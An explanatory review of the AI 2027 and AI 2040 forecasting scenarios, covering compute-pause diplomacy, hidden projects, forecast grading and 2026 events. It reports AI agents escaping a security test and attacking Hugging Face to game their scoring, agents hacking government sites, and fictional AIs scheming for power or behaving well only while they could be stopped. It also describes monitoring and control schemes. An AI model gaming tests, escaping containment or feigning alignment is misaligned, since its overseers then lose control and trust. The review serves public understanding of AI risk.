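In the early 2030s the two governments raise the ceiling quickly, then stop raising it in the middle of the decade, when AIs can do the work of the best human experts faster and at lower cost. The number of AIs doubles once or twice a year, and by 2032–33 the economy is growing by about 85% a year.

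Such growth could start a new arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Countries therefore limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and letting companies trade permits for it. They also keep the fastest industrial growth in special economic zones, which inspectors from all participating countries monitor.

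In AI 2040, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold increase, while an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in two years. Most of the increase must therefore come from linking the dividend to compute instead of to the size of the economy. It is hard to see how the government could pay people so much more unless the economy's output grew by as much.

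The pause gives researchers time to work on alignment. At first they don't assume that the AIs are trustworthy, so they keep them in secure datacenters, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to humans. The AIs' reasoning stays readable, and testers regularly try to break the security. Researchers then use the AIs to develop more honest ones, and put billions of those to work on alignment. The researchers may eventually replace today's neural networks with systems whose behaviour they can prove to be safe.

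In 2040 the governments trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Political leaders still make policy, but an AI can refuse an unjustified order to launch missiles. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says that this timing makes for a better story, and that the AIs should wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure superintelligence is safe. 80,000 Hours notes that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

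This handover resembles the one to Consensus-1 in AI 2027, except that people in AI 2040 have years to test the AIs first. If they still made a mistake, they might be unable to take the weapons back.

### Would the two governments agree?

The concessions that make the plan attractive to China could make it unacceptable to the United States. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that China would get American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. But if the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China. The countries would also have to agree on who sets the ceiling, who inspects sites linked to the military and how to share the gains, and better verification would not settle those questions.

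Kokotajlo's main reply is that the lead the United States would give up is dangerous to Americans themselves. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode by accident, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. But Kokotajlo thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on their makers under current conditions, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it in domestic politics. Americans therefore have reasons to want a deal that have little to do with China. This answers Friedman only if American leaders share Kokotajlo's view of the danger.

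Rodriguez and Cox report that he also compares the plan with American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War. The two countries had been close to enemies, and the Soviet Union continued to spy on the Manhattan Project, but their staffs were constantly in touch about how to win the war. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in the same way, instead of signing a treaty and going home. That would make the rules easier to adjust, but would require much closer relations than an ordinary arms control agreement does.

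Kokotajlo already regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until the two countries make their deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Many voters want regulation whatever China does, and a working American system would give negotiators something to extend to China. He also argues that slowing American research would slow Chinese research, because much of China's progress builds on it. One early step could be requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research.

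Kokotajlo has become somewhat more hopeful about the companies. After the release of AI 2040, about 1,000 employees signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate with other governments to do so. He told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Supporting a government's power to slow AI is a much smaller concession for a company than publishing its research and letting Chinese auditors into its datacenters, so the petition is only weak evidence that the companies would accept Plan A.

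On the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader doubted that politicians would link AI to China, since few think in terms of a race to superintelligence. The reader thought a candidate would win more votes by promising to take over the AI companies, and was surprised that none of the five plans included this. A takeover might make it easier for Washington to sign a treaty, because it would no longer have to persuade private companies. But it would defeat one of the plan's main aims. Kokotajlo regards even several companies in one country as "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalize them all.

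### How much could a hidden project do?

A supplement to AI 2040 estimates that China could hide 0.1–1.4% of the world's compute if it began a year before the deal, with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reader quotes the supplement under *Additional research for Plan A*, and one of the authors replied that this median does not allow for the chance that the United States would find the project.

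Alexander writes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in monitored datacenters. The supplement doesn't support a claim that strong, because if China had a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4% of the world's total would be 14% of China's chips.

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, but Kokotajlo's rule about compute suggests it could take less time. Suppose a leading company with 20% of the world's compute would need two years from the start of the deal to reach superintelligence. A hidden project with 1.5% would have about a thirteenth as much compute and work about 3.4 times more slowly, so it would need about seven years. It would then succeed in about 2036, during the pause, when the monitored companies are no longer making their models more capable. This estimate is rough and ignores the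 difficulty of working in secret and of replacing old chips.

Open research could shorten that time, because a hidden project can read it too. The authors therefore want most progress during the slowdown to come from additional compute, which a hidden project can't easily get, and they restrict the search for better algorithms. This makes Davidson's problem worse, since a country would have more compute to use if the deal collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that restricts compute instead and says it would be easier to enforce. But algorithms would then improve faster, which would help hidden projects. The choice depends on whether secret violation or open collapse is more dangerous.

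A sudden breakthrough would be harder to deal with. One reader estimates that 1.5 million H100-equivalents have at least as much computing power as 1.5 million human brains, so a hidden project could do a great deal if it found an algorithm as efficient as a brain. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, wanted to stop researchers from publishing such discoveries. Under that proposal, only people with security clearances could work on advanced AI, and American and Chinese officials would monitor each other's laboratories. A third reader replied that both governments would then know about any breakthrough and could secretly use it. One author added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments would adopt them.

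### Government power over chips

Critics also worry that governments would need a surveillance state to control computing. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, replies that governments could leave ordinary phones and computers alone. AI 2040 estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could do secretly. The largest training run so far to use chips in scattered locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used special AI chips. This argument holds for today's technology, but better chips and algorithms will gradually weaken it.

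Plan A would still give the American and Chinese governments great power over everyone who needs advanced chips. It tries to limit this power by having each country regulate its own companies, with no single world regulator. Kokotajlo argues that open research would also expose a regulator who treated a disfavoured company unfairly, because anyone could compare the company's work with its competitors'. He thinks this openness would also help courts and legislatures supervise a government's AIs. Publication would give them the information they need, but they would also need the power to act on it. Countries such as India would similarly gain access to advanced AI and see how others developed it, but would have little say over the ceiling.

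### Slower or faster?

Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty is a version of Plan S, consider even a careful advance too dangerous, because nobody knows when AI development will pass a point of no return. AI 2040 takes this concern seriously, and one of its authors wrote in reply to a critic that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

Alexander gives several reasons for a limited delay. Agreements between rivals often fail. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before they lapsed in 2026. A longer pause would also give hidden projects more time, and dangerous AI would come within reach of more people as technology improved. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent.

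Most of these reasons would also apply to Plan A if alignment proved difficult. The plan allows the pause to last as long as necessary, but Alexander expects the conditions that make it possible to weaken after a decade or two. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone would probably need more than ten years to solve alignment, but that it could plausibly take a few years with a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed. Plan A thus depends on making human-level AIs trustworthy enough to do most of the remaining work. Supporters of a halt doubt that researchers can safely reach that stage.

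They also disagree about how to use a longer delay. One reader suggested raising human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. One author answered that a large increase across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years, and that a small group of enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner.

People who want faster progress object that any delay would lead to more deaths and less wealth. Alexander expects this criticism from the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, and replies that Plan A would still bring far faster change than they predict. In his example, Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, and under Plan A it arrives by 2035.

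This reply depends on the authors' view of how much AI will change the economy. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to stay at about 3% a year. At that rate, the economy would be about a third larger after ten years, whereas in AI 2040 it becomes roughly 200 times larger during the 2030s. If the economists are right, no intelligence explosion was about to happen, and the plan's restrictions might only delay useful products. Alexander accepts that he is "wrong about everything" if AI produces only a few modest innovations in the 2040s.

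## How the forecasts compare with events so far

AI 2027 makes dated claims about 2025 and 2026, so readers can already check its early chapters. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team never expected every detail to come true. A wrong detail therefore matters less than whether AI is advancing at about the speed the scenario requires.

### How the authors graded 2025

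AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that quantitative measures progressed at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
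| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Rises along a projected curve | 66% of the pace on the curve first published, 104% on a corrected one |
| Largest training run | Keeps growing | Probably no larger than in February 2025, though outsiders can't be sure |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

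The 65% figure comes from averaging by category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, and the authors did not want compute to count for so much. They were grading their own work, which gave them room to be generous, but they chose the method with the lower score and published their verdict on each prediction. Later in 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, and then to between 70% and 90% in August.

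At 75% of the predicted pace, each milestone takes a third longer to reach. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and predicts a superhuman coder 23 months later, in March 2027. At the slower pace, the coder would take almost 31 months and arrive in late October 2027. Superintelligence would move from December 2027 to about October 2028. The delay is eight months for the coder and nearly 11 for superintelligence, because superintelligence was predicted for a later date.

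This calculation assumes a constant pace, but AI is expected to speed up its own development, and other changes could slow it down. At a pace of 65%, the authors calculated that the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then changed those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly.

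The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research did worst, scoring only 17%. One of the authors, replying on the blog Second Thoughts, said this was mostly because the authors now think AI helped less in early 2025 than they had believed. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the start of that year.

The evidence on that speedup was also poor. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial in which programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, whose median answer was that AI made their coding twice as fast. The two studies covered different people, tools and tasks, and only the trial measured how long the work took.

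### Critics of the forecasting model

The main model behind the dates in AI 2027 extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete with a given chance of success. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled human. The blogger titotal published a long critique of this model in 2025, and the AI Futures Project replied. Much of the dispute is about whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

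That assumption has a very large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes five months.

| Improvement needed | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 50 months | 33 months |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 100 months | 44 months |
| Any amount at all | No limit | Always under 50 months |

In the right-hand column, the date depends mostly on the shape of the curve, which a few years of data can't establish. The date changes little with how capable AI is today or how capable it needs to become.

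The AI 2027 team also found a mistake in a graph it had shared, which showed a steeper path than its model implied for a superhuman coder in March 2027. Measured against the corrected graph, progress in 2025 was slightly ahead of schedule rather than well behind. Either grade is defensible, but readers in April 2025 saw the steeper line.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had accepted other weaknesses. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they write that nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method extrapolates the gain in speed. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain three times would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast.

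FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, co-wrote the original timelines forecast but had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Applying that multiple to the scenario's own date would give early 2031. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, dismissed AI 2027 as "a work of fiction".

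### The authors' forecasts move later, then earlier

The AI 2027 team moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025. By early 2026, many people thought the scenario had failed, and the press reported 2034 as the team's new date for superintelligence. The team then moved its forecasts back toward earlier dates.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
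| Early 2026 | Automated coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines automated coding as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, at which a company would prefer its AIs alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The last row is therefore a bigger change than the dates suggest.

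In the November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was a report METR had published five days earlier.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Training compute had not started growing faster, so METR looked for other causes. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about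 1.7 times the earlier rate, the figure that Lifland and his co-authors use.

By one calculation, overall progress at 1.7 times the usual speed would put the acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. That speed requires an AI R&D progress multiplier of about 2.4 if compute supplies half of all progress and keeps growing at its usual rate. AI 2027 expected a multiplier of 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

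The finding covers only one company, and METR's staff disagreed about parts of it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic redacted some details. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

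Inferring a date in 2027 from METR's report is also uncertain. Simple extrapolations by Lifland and his co-authors give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Lifland and his co-authors don't yet know why the model was wrong, so its February date deserves less weight than the dates from the simpler extrapolations.

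The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agrees with moving the forecasts to earlier dates, but thinks people should have done so months before, when companies were already describing how fast their research was going. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises the estimate of how fast scores are rising from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate. Using only public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though Zvi always doubted this. The case that AI 2027 is back on schedule therefore depends partly on models that outsiders can't test.

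### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI, almost a year before China seeks a treaty in the AI 2027 scenario. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two countries' trade talks that month included a dialogue on AI for the first time. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round will be in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House described the same agreement but called the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

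A channel would be useful only if both sides knew what to report. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks who would answer the call and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or an intrusion that uses AI. It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines American AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive Chinese systems and doubts that Washington would know how to convince Beijing that the attack was not deliberate.

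Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In Xinhua's account, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

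In Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the two countries make a similar promise in late 2033, and both secretly break it. The real promise came seven years earlier and would be just as hard to check, since neither country can easily see who made a decision inside the other's armed forces. The real promise limits how the two countries use AI but does not slow its development.

Three days before Xi and Trump met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' datacenters. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced promises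 of more cooperation on AI but no breakthrough. The two leaders could meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. In AI 2027, the same confidence leads the president to refuse a deal. Confidence can have both effects, because the United States risks little by talking but could lose its lead by signing a treaty. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

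### Calls to slow down, pauses and a voluntary accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow improvements in model capabilities. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. In AI 2027, no American company supports slowing itself down before the crisis over Agent-4 in October 2027, and OpenBrain's rivals want rules that would slow only OpenBrain.

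Anthropic supported a slowdown but did not stop work on new models. The Indian Express reports that the company completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, the last in September or October. Some of that training may have been nearly finished when Amodei published his essay, but METR's figures show no sign that Anthropic had already slowed down.

After its agents broke into outside systems, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it stopped training its most capable models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). These pauses are evidence against the assumption that competition makes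 any pause impossible. But the first was short, and both were decisions by one company that could end them whenever it chose.

The US government has mostly left such decisions to the companies. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty. In AI 2027, the government has more power over OpenBrain because officials can add security requirements to the company's military contract.

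### The geopolitical predictions

The table compares AI 2027's claims about politics with events up to late November 2026. The last row concerns a date in 2027 that events have already overtaken.

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In mid-2026 China starts to nationalize AI research and sends over 80% of new chips to one site | Alibaba and other companies still invest separately, and Huawei's site at Horinger is far smaller than the CDZ | No public sign of it |
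| DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 | In April, Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind | Roughly right, but estimates vary |
| OpenBrain remains a private company through 2026 | The White House relies on a voluntary accord | Right so far |
| Export controls limit China to about 12% of world compute in mid-2026 | Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips | Right about the shortage, which may be worse than predicted |
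| The Pentagon starts hiring OpenBrain in late 2026 | In July 2025 it announced contracts of up to $200 million each with four AI companies | Right, but over a year too late |
| Fear for jobs brings 10,000 people to a protest in Washington in late 2026 | About 1,000 AI company employees petitioned for government power to slow AI | The public protest remains open until the end of December |
| Treaty discussions begin in August 2027 | A dialogue and an incident channel agreed in September 2026 | Talks came earlier, but there is no treaty on offer |

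The forecast in the first row is the scenario's clearest miss so far. Without centralization, China's small share of the world's chips is divided among competing companies, so no single project has the compute that keeps the fictional DeepCent in the race. A secret programme could exist, but hiding most of the country's new chips would be difficult.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from none to many months. They mostly compare released models, which probably understates the American lead now that Anthropic has several better models it hasn't released. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but outsiders have no report like METR's on them.

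American export policy has been less consistent than in the story, where restrictions only tighten. In 2026 the United States prepared to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, then closed a route for China to get American chips through other countries. Head Topics reports that Trump has also suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. A forecast that depends on China's share of compute in 2027 therefore also depends on which part of the administration prevails on export policy.

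### What the scenario missed

The race between American companies is closer than AI 2027 expected. One reader who commented on the authors' grading doubted that any company was in the lead, since different companies were ahead in different fields. The closer race supports Veld's choice of three close competitors.

The same reader thought AI 2027 had exaggerated how long companies would keep their best models to themselves, since customers seemed to get new coding models within about a month. The objection was fair in early 2026, but by November Anthropic had still not released a model it finished training in July, which is closer to the secrecy the scenario describes.

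AI 2027 also predicted that no AI misbehaviour in 2025 would be as extreme as the incidents of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors call this a potential counterexample because their prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had provoked only part of Grok's behaviour.

The incidents of 2026 were more serious than OpenBrain's discovery in AI 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian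 government data portal.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would score them, which is very different from Agent-4's plan to gain power and control its successor. But the attack shows that agents can coordinate and break into other organizations without such a plan, and it came months before a model first schemes in AI 2027. It also gave governments a concrete reason to discuss AI incidents, which may help explain the September agreement on a channel for reporting them.

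### Predictions that no one can grade yet

Some of AI 2027's figures for the end of 2026 can soon be checked, including the leading company's annual revenue of $55 billion and valuation of $2.5 trillion. One of the scenario's authors wrote on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions since the team graded them. The coding time horizon will be harder to judge, because METR needs increasingly long tasks to measure it.

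The scenario's most important events, from the theft of Agent-2 to the choice between the two endings, all come in 2027. Faster research makes these events possible sooner, but it isn't evidence that China would order a theft or that a president would refuse a treaty. In its November forecast, the AI Futures Project warns that if a company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it, and maybe its weights, but this is a prediction about security rather than a report of a theft.

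Forecasts about alignment may remain hard to grade even after their dates have passed. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong. In the racing ending, Agent-5 behaves well as long as anyone can stop it, so a 2027 without an alignment disaster would be equally consistent with that ending and with developers having succeeded.
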